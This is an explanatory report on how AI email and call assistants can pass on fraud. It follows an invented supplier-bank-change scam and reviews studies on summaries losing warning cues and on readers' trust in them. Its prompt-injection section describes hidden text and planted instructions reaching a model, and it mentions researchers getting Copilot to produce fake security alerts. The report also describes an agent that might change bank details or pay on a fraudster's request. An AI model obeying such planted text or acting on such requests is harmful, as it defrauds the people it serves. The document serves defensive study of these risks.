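# How attackers can use AI inbox and call assistants to pass on fraud

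## What do inbox and call assistants do between a sender and a reader?

An inbox or call assistant is an AI system that transcribes, summarises, sorts or answers a person's messages or phone calls. Most run on large language models, the text-generating programs behind chatbots such as Google's Gemini and Microsoft's Copilot. The person using the assistant, the reader, sees its output first and may never open the original message.

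Inboxes also receive messages from fraudsters. A phishing message deceives its recipient into giving up secrets or money or opening a harmful link. Google gives the example of an email that seems to come from the recipient's bank and asks for account information. Phishing is a form of social engineering, which means using deception and persuasion, rather than a technical flaw, to get a person or an AI agent to act.

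People catch a good deal of fraud by noticing that something seems wrong. Apple (2025) tells its customers to watch for a sender's address that does not match the company's name, a link that does not lead to the company's website, and a message that looks unlike the company's earlier ones. These are cues, meaning features of a message or call that help tell fraud from honest contact. Apple's advice assumes that the customer sees the message itself, but a customer who uses an assistant may see a paraphrase instead.

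### The four jobs

Assistants mostly transcribe phone calls. Call Screen, on Google's Pixel phones, answers a call, asks who is calling and why, and shows the reply as live text. Google's *Screen your calls before you answer them* warns that Call Screen "won't always fully understand and transcribe what a caller said". The iPhone has had a similar feature since iOS 26. MacRumors' *Get Your iPhone to Ask Callers Who They Are Before You Answer* describes how it puts an unknown caller on hold and displays a transcript of the name and reason they give. Microsoft offers Intelligent Call Delegation in Teams for office lines, so far only to customers in an early-access programme. It can transcribe the call and write a summary afterwards.

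Email summaries have spread furthest. On 10 November 2026, Google (2026) began extending its AI Overviews, which appear at the top of long email threads, to all adult users of Workspace, its package for companies and schools. They are on by default. In Outlook, readers who turn on the Prioritize feature see a short summary in the message list instead of the email's first line, according to Microsoft's *Prioritize my inbox*. As of May 2026, Apple's Mail program for the Mac showed a summary under every unread email unless the reader chose to see the opening lines; Apple also provides a button for a longer summary. On an iPhone with iOS 27, the reader can press on an email and ask Siri to summarise it, according to MacRumors' *iOS 27*. The difference between these designs matters for fraud because a summary that replaces the first line reaches people who never asked for one, whereas a reader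 who asks for a summary has usually opened the email or at least picked it out.

Sorting, or triage, determines what the reader sees first. Gmail's AI Inbox collects important emails and things to do on one page. Mehta (2026) reported in *More Gmail users can now use Gemini to skim through work emails* that it reached paying Workspace customers in October 2026, but only English-speaking ones in the United States. According to Google's *Gmail is entering the Gemini era*, it identifies important people from the reader's contacts, how often the reader emails them, and relationships it infers from the content of messages. Outlook's Prioritize feature marks each new email as high, normal or low priority. Microsoft lists the people on the thread, their job titles and the content among the factors, and adds that Copilot tends to mark emails that require action as more important. Prioritize does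 not assess mail that the sender has marked as low importance. Apple's Priority Messages feature moves time-sensitive emails to the top of the inbox, and Apple has a similar feature for notifications.

Some assistants only suggest replies, while others can carry out tasks. Gmail's Suggested Replies, Apple's Smart Reply and Copilot's drafting tool in Outlook all write text that the reader can edit before sending. Copilot can also pin, flag, archive or delete messages, according to Microsoft's *Frequently asked questions about Copilot in Outlook*. Apple's *What’s new in iOS 27* introduces a beta feature that lets Siri act across several apps. An assistant that can take actions such as replying, opening links or paying is an agent. Microsoft's call service is already a limited agent, since it can book a meeting with a caller while the reader is away. Gmail may go further. *Google could soon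 let Gemini handle your Gmail inbox for you* (Gangwar, 2026) describes an unreleased feature that would let readers hand tasks from AI Inbox to Gemini, which would wait for confirmation before sending any email.

### An invented email

An example with invented names makes the rest easier to follow. Ruth Keller pays the bills at Alder Joinery, a small furniture maker. For six years Alder has bought its oak from Northgate Timber, whose emails come from addresses ending in northgate-timber.example. Ruth's contact there is Tom.

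One Tuesday, a fraudster emails Ruth under the name "Northgate Timber Accounts". The fraudster claims that Northgate has changed banks and gives new account details for the open £18,400 invoice. The email adds that this month's delivery will slip unless the money arrives by Friday, and that Ruth should send any questions by email because the office phones are out of service during a move. A link at the bottom, labelled with the address of Northgate's website, supposedly leads to a letter from the bank. The email contains six cues that it is fraudulent.

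| Cue | Where it sits | What Ruth is used to |
|---|---|---|
| The address ends in northgate-timber-billing.example | The "From" header | northgate-timber.example |
| The link leads to a different site from the one on its label | The code behind the link | Links to Northgate's own site |
| The new account is in the name of an unrelated company | The body | An account in Northgate's name |
| Payment is due within three days, with a threat to the delivery | The body | Thirty days to pay |
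| Ruth is not to phone | The body | Tom picks up |
| "Dear Customer", and no order number | The body's style and layout | "Hi Ruth", and the order number in the subject line |

Apple's list of warning signs includes the address, the link and the unfamiliar style. It doesn't include the deadline or the discouragement from phoning, though both help the fraudster by leaving Ruth less time and fewer ways to check. No single cue proves fraud, since suppliers do change banks and some send invoices from a second domain. Together, the six cues should be enough to make Ruth ring Tom on the number she already has.

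### From the sending server to the screen

The fraudster's mail server connects to the server that receives Alder's mail and sends it an envelope, headers and a body. The envelope holds the addresses that the servers use for delivery. The headers include the "From" line, the subject and the date. The body is usually in HTML, the formatting language of web pages, often with a plain-text copy.

Before passing the email on, the receiving server tries to determine where it came from. It relies mainly on two checks, each narrow in scope.

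SPF (Sender Policy Framework) checks whether a server may send mail for a domain. The domain's owner publishes a list of permitted servers in the domain name system, the internet's public directory. The receiving server takes the domain from the return address on the envelope, looks up the list and checks whether the connecting server is on it. Ruth never sees the envelope, and its return address can differ from the "From" line on her screen.

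With DKIM (DomainKeys Identified Mail), the sending server signs the body and some of the headers with a private key, and the matching public key is in the domain's public records. A valid signature means that someone with that domain's key signed the message and that nobody has altered the signed parts since. The signing domain can also differ from the one in the "From" line. A third standard, DMARC, addresses this by requiring at least one of the two checks to pass for a domain that matches the visible "From" address. The domain's owner can ask other servers to reject or quarantine mail that fails.

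These checks make it hard to forge Northgate's real address, provided that Northgate has set them up strictly. The fraudster instead registered northgate-timber-billing.example, published a list of permitted servers and a key for it, and sent the email from there. The email correctly passes SPF, DKIM and DMARC, because it does come from that domain. None of the three checks tests whether the domain has anything to do with Northgate Timber. They do not cover the display name either, which a sender can set to almost anything. An email that a thief sent from Tom's own account, using his password, would also pass. An assistant or person who treats "authenticated" as "genuine" is therefore making a mistake.

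The provider's spam and phishing filters also check the email around this point. If they let it through, the mail software assembles a prompt, the text that the language model will work from. A prompt for a summary typically contains the developer's standing instructions (such as to keep it to two sentences and mention any deadlines), followed by the email. The developer decides how much of the email to include. If the software passes on the display name but not the address, the model cannot detect the extra word in the domain. If the software reduces the HTML to plain text, the link's label may remain while its destination is lost.

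The conversion can also give the model text that the reader can't see. HTML can hide text, for instance by making it white on a white background, but software that extracts the text may still pick it up. In Microsoft's system, hidden text in an email or attachment enters the search index and so becomes available to Copilot, according to Office 365 for IT Pros' *Microsoft Defender for Office 365 Blocks Prompt Injections*.

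The model generates a summary from the prompt. For Ruth's email, the summary (also invented) might read, "Northgate Timber has changed banks. Pay the £18,400 invoice to the new account by Friday to avoid a delivery delay." Ruth sees the summary in her message list, next to the display name and the subject. She has to click once or twice to see the full address and the body.

The sender chooses the display name, the subject, every word of the body, visible or hidden, the labels and destinations of the links, the importance flag and the time of arrival. They also control the records of any domain they own, and so whether their mail from it passes the checks. They cannot edit Northgate's records, the developer's instructions or Ruth's list of contacts. They also cannot change her past correspondence with Northgate, which makes it one of the better things to compare a new email against.

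### Instructions inside the message

The developer's instructions and the sender's words end up in the same prompt, so the model may treat text in a message as an instruction instead of as content to process. This is called prompt injection. The attacker doesn't need direct access to the assistant. Google points out that it is enough to share malicious content with a user who then refers to it in a request, for example by asking for a summary.

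Developers have largely solved a related problem in ordinary software. Attackers used to type database commands into web forms, and carelessly written sites would run them. The fix was to send the command and the visitor's text to the database separately. The database interprets the command first, then treats whatever the visitor typed only as a value, such as a surname, even if it looks like a command.

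A language model has no such stage. It receives the whole prompt as one sequence of tokens (words and pieces of words) and computes each new token from all of them. Developers can put markers around the email and train the model to treat anything between them as content rather than instructions. This makes the model less likely to follow instructions in the email, but a sender who finds the right wording may still get the model to follow them. The model also cannot ignore what the email means, since it has to interpret the sentences to summarise them.

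Ruth's email contains no prompt injection. Its sender wrote it to persuade a person, and every sentence in it is one a supplier might write. A filter that looks only for planted instructions would find nothing, and the assistant could still help the fraudster.

### Omission, steering and compliance

An assistant can help a fraudster in three ways, which have different causes and call for different remedies.

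An assistant can leave out signs of fraud. The invented summary above keeps the deadline, but as a useful fact rather than a warning, and drops the other five cues. Cue loss is the disappearance of such cues when a message becomes a transcript or a summary. The attacker needs no skill to cause it and may not even know that Ruth uses an assistant. The summary also presents the sender's claim as fact: Northgate "has changed banks". Laundering occurs when an assistant restates a fraudulent request and makes it look more credible, although no one has checked it.

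The sender can also steer the assistant by writing the message to get the summary or ranking they want. One method is prompt injection. Plain wording may also work, because Outlook's Prioritize feature favours emails that ask for action, such as Ruth's, which asks for it by Friday.

The assistant can also comply with the request. An agent with access to Alder's accounts might change the bank details on file and schedule the payment, or just write back to confirm that the money is on its way. The damage depends on what the agent has permission to do. The obvious safeguard is to make it wait for a person's approval, as Google reportedly plans to do for emails that Gemini writes, but this offers less protection if Ruth decides whether to approve the payment by reading the summary.

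## Which signs of fraud does a summary remove?

A short summary tends to keep the sender's request and drop most of the details that would make a reader doubt it. Some of these details are more likely to be kept than others, so how much of the warning is lost depends on which ones the message contained.

### Five kinds of cue

The *NIST Phish Scale User Guide* (Dawkins and Jacobs, 2023), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, lists 23 cues that an email is phishing. It is for organisations that test their own staff with fake phishing emails. A trainer counts the cues in an email, and a low count means people will find it hard to recognise as phishing. The guide sorts the cues into errors, technical indicators, visual presentation, language and content, and common tactics. For summaries, it is more useful to group them by what happens to them when a model shortens the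 message.

Summaries are most likely to drop sender and link data, such as the sender's full address, the site behind a link and the type of an attachment. *MultiPhishGuard* (2025) notes that researchers usually divide an email into headers, links and body text. Only the body contains sentences to summarise, and a one-line summary has little room for a web address.

A summary removes almost all the signs of fraud in a message's wording and presentation, such as spelling mistakes, clumsy layout, an outdated logo, a generic greeting or a missing signature. The model writes every summary in the same neutral style, so the summary of a badly spelled threat reads as smoothly as that of a well-written invoice.

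A summary usually removes a fraudulent message's capital letters, flattery and request for secrecy. It can keep some of the pressure by presenting a deadline as a fact or a threat as a reason to act.

The Phish Scale scores single emails, so it doesn't cover how a conversation develops. In a thread or a phone call, much of the evidence is in who brought up money first, whether the other side answered questions, and whether the story changed. Suppose Ruth writes back to ask which order the £18,400 is for. The reply ignores her question and brings the deadline forward to Thursday. She asks again, and the next email still doesn't answer but adds that Northgate has put her account on hold. A summary of the thread might read, "Northgate needs payment by Thursday; account on hold." This describes the current situation fairly, but it leaves out that the sender twice avoided a question any supplier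 could answer.

How well an email fits past dealings can help either the attacker or the recipient. The Phish Scale has a separate rating, "premise alignment", for how well an email's story suits the recipient's job and circumstances, and a good fit makes phishing harder to spot. Ruth's email fits in outline, because Alder does buy from Northgate and has an open invoice, but the account holder, payment terms and greeting are all new. The summary keeps the outline and drops most of the details.

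Developers design summarisers to keep the main point of a message and leave out the rest. Apple advertises its Mail summaries as a way to "cut to the chase". Crikey's *Apple's new AI feature rewords scam messages* (2025) describes Apple's sample notification, which reduces a group chat to a plan for brunch after soccer and two suggested venues. This works well for honest mail, because nobody needs to be told that a colleague wrote from her usual address and said hello. In a fraudulent message, however, the request is the part the fraudster prepared most carefully, while many of the signs of fraud are details the fraudster failed to hide.

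### Ruth's email, cue by cue

The bad summary of Ruth's email was "Northgate Timber has changed banks. Pay the £18,400 invoice to the new account by Friday to avoid a delivery delay." The table covers her six cues.

| Cue in the email | Kind | What became of it |
|---|---|---|
| Address ending in northgate-timber-billing.example | Sender and link data | Lost: the summary has only the company's name |
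| Link to a site other than the one on its label | Sender and link data | Lost: the summary mentions neither the link nor the bank's letter |
| Account in an unrelated company's name | Fit with past dealings | Lost: it became "the new account" |
| Three days to pay, with a threat to the delivery | Tone and pressure | Half kept: the deadline and the delay remain, but as helpful information |
| Ruth is not to phone | Tone and pressure | Lost: it isn't part of what she has to do |
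| "Dear Customer" and no order number | Wording and errors | Lost: summaries skip greetings |

Lack of space only partly explains these omissions. Including "in another company's name" would have added four words and might well have led Ruth to pick up the phone. The model had the account holder's name, but a request for a short summary doesn't indicate that the name matters more than the amount. The summary may have left out the address because the model never received it.

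Losing cues matters only if people use them, and a recent experiment suggests that they do. *Nebulon Enterprise Simulated Threats for Phishing Research (NEST-Phish)* (Winokur, Treiman and colleagues, 2026) reports 4,380 judgments from 30 people on 146 invented workplace emails. They correctly identified 74.7% of the phishing emails and 88.8% of the honest ones. The researchers counted six features in each email: links, attachments, generic greetings, urgent language, outside senders and requests for personal information. Each additional feature raised the odds of recognising a phishing email by nearly half, but lowered the odds of correctly accepting an honest one by about a third.

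A summary that removes such features should therefore lead people to miss more scams and suspect fewer honest emails. This is an inference, because nobody in the experiment read a summary. The participants had also just completed a short training module and knew they were looking for phishing, whereas Ruth is busy and isn't looking for it.

Some cues are more useful than others. In the Nebulon emails, 74% of phishing messages but only 18% of honest ones appeared to come from an outside sender, while generic greetings appeared in 61% of phishing messages and 46% of honest ones. The researchers constructed these emails, so the percentages reflect their view of phishing, not a count of real mail. Still, they support the common-sense view that Ruth loses far more when a summary leaves out the sender's address than when it leaves out "Dear Customer".

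### A ceiling on what a summary can reveal

A result from information theory sets a limit on what any summary can offer. Let F stand for whether the message is fraud, M for the message and S for its summary. The mutual information I(F;M) measures, in bits, how much knowing the message reduces uncertainty about whether it is fraud. If a model computes the summary from the message alone, then

I(F;S) ≤ I(F;M).

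The proof is short. There are two ways to split up the information about F that the message and the summary carry together:

I(F;M,S) = I(F;M) + I(F;S|M)

I(F;M,S) = I(F;S) + I(F;M|S)

The term I(F;S|M) is what the summary adds for someone who already knows the whole message. It is zero, because the model had nothing else to work from. (Language models do pick words partly at random, but that randomness has nothing to do with whether the message is fraud.) Setting the two lines equal gives

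I(F;M) = I(F;S) + I(F;M|S).

The last term is the information lost in the summary, and it can't be negative. This is the data processing inequality, which holds however capable the model is.

As an invented example, suppose that half of all emails announcing new bank details are fraudulent, and that the sender's address looks wrong in 80% of the fraudulent ones and 10% of the honest ones. A reader who checks the address can raise their estimate of the chance of fraud from 50% to 89% if it looks wrong, or lower it to 18% if it looks right. On average, the check provides about 0.4 bits of information out of a possible 1. If the summary omits the address and nothing else distinguishes the emails, the reader's estimate stays at 50%.

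Laundering is a problem for the same reason: a summary can make Ruth more confident without giving her any further grounds for confidence.

The inequality compares the summary with the full message, but Ruth often only glances at the message. If a model reads the complete address and the link's destination, she could learn more about the risk from its summary than from her glance. An assistant with access to Alder's old emails could help her more, because its summary would depend on both the message and the archive, A, and the upper bound on its information about F would rise to I(F;M,A). The assistant could report that the new account holder appears on none of Northgate's earlier invoices, which Ruth could not learn from the email alone.

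Even models from 2023 could find this kind of evidence when asked. In *ChatSpamDetector*, Koide, Fukushi and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-4 the headers and body of about 2,000 emails and asked it to look for impersonated brands, mismatches in the sender's name or address, and misleading links. GPT-4 classified 99.7% of the emails correctly, even though the researchers had removed the DKIM and DMARC authentication data. The phishing and legitimate emails came from different collections, which may have made them easier to tell apart. In an example from *Enhancing Phishing Email Identification with Large Language Models* (2025), Llama 3.1 detected an unrelated address on an email supposedly from Facebook, as well as an image, hidden from the reader, with a suspicious web address.

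The ordinary view of an email doesn't set a high standard either. *SoK* (2024), a review of a decade of research on deceptive emails, describes 13 tricks with senders, links and attachments that mail programs should protect people against. Most of the seven programs in its tests needed improvement. A summary could be safer than the inbox it replaces, but only if the developer gives the model the headers and link destinations and asks it to report any problems with them.

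### A test on real scam calls

The clearest measurement of lost fraud cues comes from phone calls, as a by-product of privacy research. A large model in the cloud can often recognise a scam from a transcript, but the transcript may be full of private details. Wang, Cheung and colleagues (2025), in *One Size Fits All?*, designed a system called MASK that cleans these details from the transcript on the user's device before it goes to the cloud. They compared several ways of doing this, including summarising the transcript.

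The transcripts came from real phone calls in Chinese, some scams and some honest. Shen, Wang and colleagues (2024) had collected the scam calls from YouTube and other public platforms and transcribed them by machine for *Combating Phone Scams with LLM-based Detection*. Wang and colleagues had Qwen3-4b, a model small enough to run on a phone, condense each call into one brief statement. They told it to include the main events, actions and facts, and to leave out names, identifiers, contact details and subjective commentary. In a separate condition, software replaced names, numbers, places and organisations with category labels and left the rest of the transcript intact.

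Four much larger models then classified each call as a scam or not. The table gives each model's recall, the share of scam calls it flagged.

| Detector | Full transcript | Names and numbers masked | Summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.94 | 0.92 | 0.76 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.78 |
| Qwen2.5-Max | 0.96 | 1.00 | 0.76 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.72 |

The detectors missed 4% to 6% of the scams when given full transcripts and 22% to 28% when given summaries. They did not raise more false alarms with summaries. When a detector flagged a summarised call as a scam, it was right at least 97% of the time.

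The results for masked transcripts suggest that recall dropped because the summaries condensed the calls, rather than because they left out names and numbers. Masking removed all the personal details that the researchers' software could detect, while summarising removed about 90% of them. Yet masking hardly affected recall, and its main drawback was some extra false alarms from Qwen2.5-Max. The detectors' explanations also point to condensation. For masked transcripts, they covered impersonation, urgency and how the call had escalated, but for summaries they were brief and covered general risks such as a request for money. Wang and colleagues conclude that the summaries often left out the details of the interaction that separate a complex scam from an honest dispute.

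The experiment was probably small. Wang and colleagues do not state the number of calls, but their results are consistent with 50 scam calls and 50 honest ones. If that is right, each detector caught 9 to 12 fewer scams when it read summaries. A gap of that size is unlikely to be due to chance. The agreement between the four detectors is weaker support than it looks, though, because all four read the same summaries and one poor summary could mislead them all.

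The choice of summariser is a bigger problem. Qwen3-4b has only four billion parameters, and small models did worse than large ones when the team tested them as detectors. The instruction to omit commentary may also have excluded helpful remarks, such as that the caller became threatening when the victim hesitated. Masking doesn't show whether the losses came from the small model, the ban on commentary or condensing the text. To find out, someone would have to repeat the test with a stronger summariser and without the ban. The best models of late 2026 are far more capable than Qwen3-4b, so the loss of about a fifth of the scams is not a forecast for a current assistant.

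The calls themselves also limit what one can infer. Shen, Wang and colleagues found that a simple program using 50 telltale words could sort the real calls perfectly, which suggests that the scams were fairly obvious. When they generated new conversations in which scam and honest calls shared those words, the program's recall fell to 0.16. Obvious scams probably survive summarising better than subtle ones, so a summary might remove more of the signs of scams that rely on slow persuasion. Results also depend on the detector. *It Warned Me Just at the Right Moment* (Shen, Luo and colleagues, 2025) reports recall of 0.72 to 0.96 for five models on full transcripts of real calls, so a weak detector can miss as many scams with the whole transcript as a strong one misses with a summary. This doesn't undermine the comparison in MASK, which measures each detector against its own baseline, but the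 absolute figures may not carry over to other systems.

Finally, the detectors were models instructed to look for fraud. Their results don't show how people would judge a summary they read between meetings, without such instructions.

### Apple Intelligence and the tax scam

The best-known case outside the laboratory involves Apple Intelligence, the AI features Apple introduced in 2024. On 5 August that year, Android Authority's *Apple Intelligence is falling for phishing emails* reported that a test version of iOS 18.1 was marking phishing emails as priority messages. The report relied on posts by several Reddit users. Android Authority inferred that the software judged emails by their text and ignored the sender's address, but did not describe any test of this.

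The features reached the public later that year. In January 2025, Crikey, an Australian news site, described an iPhone user it called Steve, whose phone had summarised and prioritised a fake email about his taxes. The notification listed income tax of 751.23 Australian dollars as "pending preparation for Lodgement". Jeremy Howard, an honorary professor at the University of Queensland, had posted a screenshot of another scam that his phone had marked as a priority and summarised as being for security purposes. A third user had posted a summary of a text message that claimed to come from the US Postal Service. Daswin De Silva, a professor of AI at La Trobe University, told Crikey that summaries could remove the signs of legitimacy and so make every message look the same.

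The screenshots are good evidence that Apple's software summarised some scams without a warning and gave some of them priority, but how often it did so is unknown. Crikey's headline also claimed that the rewording made scams "look more legit", but the article doesn't show the summaries alongside the original messages or identify anyone who lost money because of a summary. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 892* lists five press reports and describes the harm as alleged. The five reports are not independent, since at least one repeats Android Authority's story.

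Apple's first changes responded to a different complaint, that its software had produced false summaries of news stories, including the BBC's. In January 2025 the company promised to make clear when AI had written a summary, according to the BBC's *Apple urged to withdraw 'out of control' AI news alerts*. With iOS 18.3, Apple put notification summaries in italics and suspended them for news and entertainment apps, as MacRumors (2025) reported. The suspended summaries returned in iOS 26 with a warning about errors and a footer reading "Summarized by Apple Intelligence", according to 9to5Mac. Ruth can tell from such a label that AI wrote the summary, but not that the sender's address was wrong.

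Apple has added separate protections against scams. Apple says that Messages in iOS 26 moves suspected spam to its own folder and disables the links in it. iOS 27 added Impersonation Risk Detection, but it is off by default, according to Christoffel (2026) in *iOS 27 adds scam-prevention feature to iPhone, here’s how to enable it*. Apps on iOS 27 can also check whether a scammer may be coaching the user through a payment or another risky step. According to Apple's *Meet Trust Insights*, this check uses timing, patterns of interaction and basic sensor data, but never the content of Messages or Mail. If Ruth's bank used the check in its app, it might interrupt her just before she pays. None of these measures would restore the cues that the summary had dropped.

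### Scams without spelling mistakes

This problem may be shrinking, because fraudsters can now use AI to write their messages, which leaves few language errors for a summary to remove.

A summary removes spelling and grammar errors, but people also use other cues to spot fraud. Winokur and colleagues kept grammatical errors rare in their emails because real workplace phishing doesn't always contain them, and participants still caught about three quarters of the phishing. *SoK* (2025), a study of phishing written by language models (unrelated to the review of mail programs), found that automated rewriting changed the wording that detectors rely on but not the requested action. It recommends that detectors focus on the intent and the requested action.

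When a fraudulent email is well written, the other signs of fraud matter more. A fraudster can use AI to polish the email to Ruth, but that won't produce a northgate-timber.example address or a bank account in Northgate's name. The bad summary omitted both the false address and the name on the account. But it kept the request to pay an old supplier through a new account, which is suspicious however well the email is written. If Alder required Ruth to phone the supplier on a known number before accepting any change of bank details, she would know to call even from this summary.

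## Do people trust a summary more than the message behind it?

Nobody seems to have published a direct test of this for fraud. Such a test would show some people a set of honest and fraudulent emails, show others only an assistant's summaries of them, and compare how often each group fell for the fraud. The nearest evidence comes from research on phishing advice, phishing warnings and AI summaries of other material. It suggests that people sometimes trust an automated tool more than they should, but also that a well-designed summary could help them more than the email alone.

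### The laundering hypothesis

According to the laundering hypothesis, a reader is more likely to believe a fraudulent request when an assistant restates it, even if the words are the same. The reader would judge the request by the assistant's track record instead of the sender's, and assume the assistant had checked the request when it had only restated it. This effect is separate from cue loss, which changes what the reader sees.

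Some invented numbers show how to tell the two effects apart. Suppose that 25 out of 100 bookkeepers would pay the £18,400 after reading the fraudster's whole email. If the fraudster sent only the two sentences of the bad summary, 40 would pay, because most of the cues are gone. If the same two sentences appeared as an assistant's summary, 50 would pay. In symbols,

p(summary) − p(email) = [p(short) − p(email)] + [p(summary) − p(short)]

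where p(short) is the share who pay after reading the two sentences as an email from the sender. Cue loss accounts for the 15 points in the left-hand bracket and laundering for the 10 points in the right-hand one. An experiment without the middle group would give only the total of 25. The split matters because the remedies differ. Developers can reduce cue loss by putting more of the evidence into the summary, but if laundering does most of the harm, they also need to change how the summary presents the request.

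It is also possible to put a number on the mistake of taking a restatement for a check. Suppose an assistant really does screen emails, with a recall of r (the share of frauds it catches) and a false positive rate of f (the share of honest emails it wrongly flags). When it raises no alarm, the odds of fraud should be multiplied by

(1 − r) / (1 − f).

With r = 0.9 and f = 0.05, this factor is about 0.105. If Ruth had put the chance of fraud at 50%, she could reasonably lower it to about 10%. An assistant that only summarises never raises an alarm, so r and f are both zero, the factor is 1 and her estimate should stay at 50%. If she lowers it anyway, she is crediting the assistant with a check it never made. Her provider's phishing filter did check the email, but it let the original through too, so she has no reason to trust the summary more than the original.

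### Where the extra trust might come from

Readers may trust a summary more because it is in the assistant's voice. "Northgate Timber has changed banks" presents the sender's claim as a statement by the assistant, which has been right all week about meetings and deliveries. If readers believe the claim because they trust the assistant, people who trust AI more should be easier to persuade. *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes* (2025) reports this pattern, though not on every measure, both for search summaries that stressed benefits and for those that stressed harms.

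The reasons given in a fraudulent email may also help the attacker. *When AI Persuades* (2026) describes an attack in which the AI's answer is wrong and the attacker changes only the explanation, to keep people trusting the answer. Most participants based their trust on the explanation. Ruth's fraudster also gave explanations, such as the office move that keeps her from phoning, and an assistant might repeat them in its own words.

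A fluent explanation can seem useful even when much of it is wrong. In *CyberCane* (2026), an annotator checked a model's explanations of phishing verdicts against the stored evidence and found that 28.8% of the sentences contradicted that evidence. The annotator still rated 96 of 119 explanations helpful. The ratings are one person's opinion, but that person had been checking the explanations sentence by sentence, which Ruth would not do.

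Readers may also trust a summary more because of where it appears. The mail program shows it in its own part of the screen, where readers are used to seeing genuine notices. ASLM's *Important Security Alert*, a notice to the organisation's staff, warned that a fake alert inside a summary seems legitimate because it appears to come from the trusted assistant. Underhill (2026) reported in *AI Email Summaries Create a New Phishing Attack Surface* that researchers at the security company Permiso got Copilot to produce such alerts. Neither source has data on how many readers would believe one, so this part of the hypothesis is plausible but untested.

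Finally, a busy reader may never open the original, even without any special trust in the assistant. *Eyes on the Phish(er)* (2024), a study of how people process email, found that paying attention to the sender made them less susceptible to phishing, and that first impressions strongly affected how much they trusted an email. A reader who stops at the summary gets a first impression from it and may never look at the sender's address.

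### An experiment with product reviews

The best evidence on summaries and their originals comes from a study of online shopping. *First Impressions* (Wang, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) asked 278 people in the United States to consider buying four Amazon products for a friend. For each product, participants read the seller's description, then an AI summary of customer reviews and four of the reviews themselves, in either order. They rated the product on a five-point scale after reading each of the three. The researchers had edited Amazon's real summaries to make a positive and a negative version of each, so the summary sometimes contradicted the reviews.

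According to the researchers' statistical model, a summary shifted people's attitudes in its own direction by about 0.9 points when they read it before the reviews, but by 0.4 points when they read it afterwards. The reviews had a similar influence whether people read them first or second. When a summary and the reviews disagreed, people moved more towards the reviews. They also ranked the reviews as more helpful, and often underestimated how much the summaries had influenced them.

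This is a concern for summaries in a message list, which are designed to be read first. Anyone who goes on to open the email is better off, since the original material could overturn a first impression. But the reviews were honest descriptions by customers, while a fraudster writes the email to deceive, so opening it helps Ruth only if she notices the cues in it.

The experiment also gives some reason to think that false reassurance is less powerful than a warning. When the summary came first, the model's estimates imply that a negative one lowered attitudes by about 1.5 points, while a positive one raised them by only 0.3. Part of this gap may be due to the scale, because people who already liked the product from the seller's description had little room to rate it higher. If the same pattern holds for email, an assistant that points out a problem would affect readers more than one that makes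 a fraud sound routine.

### Automation bias

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines automation bias as the tendency to rely too much on automated outputs while discounting contradictory information. In its review of earlier research, *Trusting the Tool* (2026) explains that psychologists distinguish errors of commission, where a person follows wrong advice, from errors of omission, where a person misses a problem because the tool didn't flag it. Ruth could make both errors at once by paying as the summary suggests and overlooking the address it leaves out.

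The strongest evidence on phishing comes from a trial of Microsoft's Phishing Triage Agent, which sorts the suspicious emails that employees report. *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (Bono, 2025) describes how 167 professional security analysts each classified 25 real emails. Some saw the agent's verdict and reasons, while a control group did not. The analysts could examine each email's source text, a list of its links and screenshots of the linked pages, but were told not to visit the links. Their pay depended on accuracy and speed.

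The agent had made no mistakes on these emails, so Bono planted some. For example, Bono labeled a phishing email that impersonated Microsoft 365 "not malicious" and attached the reasons the agent had given for a genuine Microsoft 365 email. The table shows how often the analysts classified the emails correctly.

| Agent's verdict | True nature of the email | Correct with the agent's verdict | Correct without it |
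|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious | Malicious | 88% | 82% |
| Not malicious | Honest | 86% | 65% |
| Malicious (planted error) | Honest | 46% | 52% |
| Not malicious (planted error) | Malicious | 54% | 83% |

A false reassurance raised the share of analysts who missed the phishing email from 17% (about 9 of 52) to 46% (about 26 of 56). Each analyst saw only one such email, but chance is unlikely to explain a gap this large. False alarms had no clear effect. The analysts seem to have investigated the emails the agent called malicious and been less careful with the others.

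They had reason to trust the agent. Bono had told them that 95% of its "not malicious" verdicts were correct, and it helped them with honest emails. Bono even concludes that analysts needn't review the emails the agent clears. Ruth has less reason to trust her summary, because it comes from an assistant that may have checked nothing.

The trial is an imperfect guide to summaries for two reasons. An explicit "not malicious" verdict reassures more than a summary that raises no concern. The agent also put the emails it classed as malicious at the front of the queue, while the control group saw theirs in random order. Analysts with the agent therefore reached the planted "not malicious" email after the apparent threats, when they may have been less alert anyway. Another group saw emails in the agent's order but without verdicts, which could separate the effect of the order from that of the verdicts,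 but Bono's comparison of the planted errors leaves this group out.

Faulty advice can mislead ordinary email users too. In *Judging Phishing under Uncertainty*, Saka, Vakali and colleagues (2025) at Edinburgh asked 489 people to judge emails with and without guidance. One group received generic tips, another received accurate advice based on features of each email, and a third received similar advice with occasional errors of the kind an AI system might make. Advice about the specific email worked better than generic tips, but errors in it could lower people's accuracy. The advice was explicitly about phishing, so people had good reason to treat it as a check. An ordinary summary might have a weaker effect, or a more insidious one if readers don't realise they are relying on it for safety.

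Morales Flores, Jhaveri and colleagues (2025) tested something closer to everyday use of an assistant in *The Impact of LLM Assistance on User Spam Detection*. They showed 295 people two spam and two honest emails in an imitation of Gmail, and gave 140 of the participants a chatbot based on GPT-3.5-turbo. They deliberately chose two emails that the model had already classified correctly and two that it had got wrong. It had classified a work-from-home scam as honest, partly because the email had a professional tone and no urgent language. They conclude that the chatbot may not improve the judgments of confident, knowledgeable users, and that even these users may rely on it for some of their thinking. However, participants had to ask the chatbot for its opinion, whereas a summary appears without the user asking for it.

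### Reasons for doubt

*Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that didn't. Many of the nine used paid online workers who had no stake or expertise in the task, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. The effect was much weaker, or absent, when experts did tasks that resembled their own work. However, Bono's result suggests that even an experienced bookkeeper might trust a bad summary of an invoice, since the analysts were professionals doing a familiar job for performance-related pay.

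People can also trust security tools too little. SoS-VO's *Phishing for Billions* describes research by Steelman, Schuetz and Syler on why people hesitate to use tools that identify and delete phishing emails with near-perfect accuracy. People prefer to use their own judgment and want to know how the tool works. This reluctance is compatible with laundering, because letting software delete emails obviously gives up control, while someone reading a summary may feel that the decision is still entirely their own.

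### Warnings, and where readers meet them

If readers follow what the assistant tells them, it could warn them about possible fraud. Experiments show that phishing warnings can work, but only if they are in the right place.

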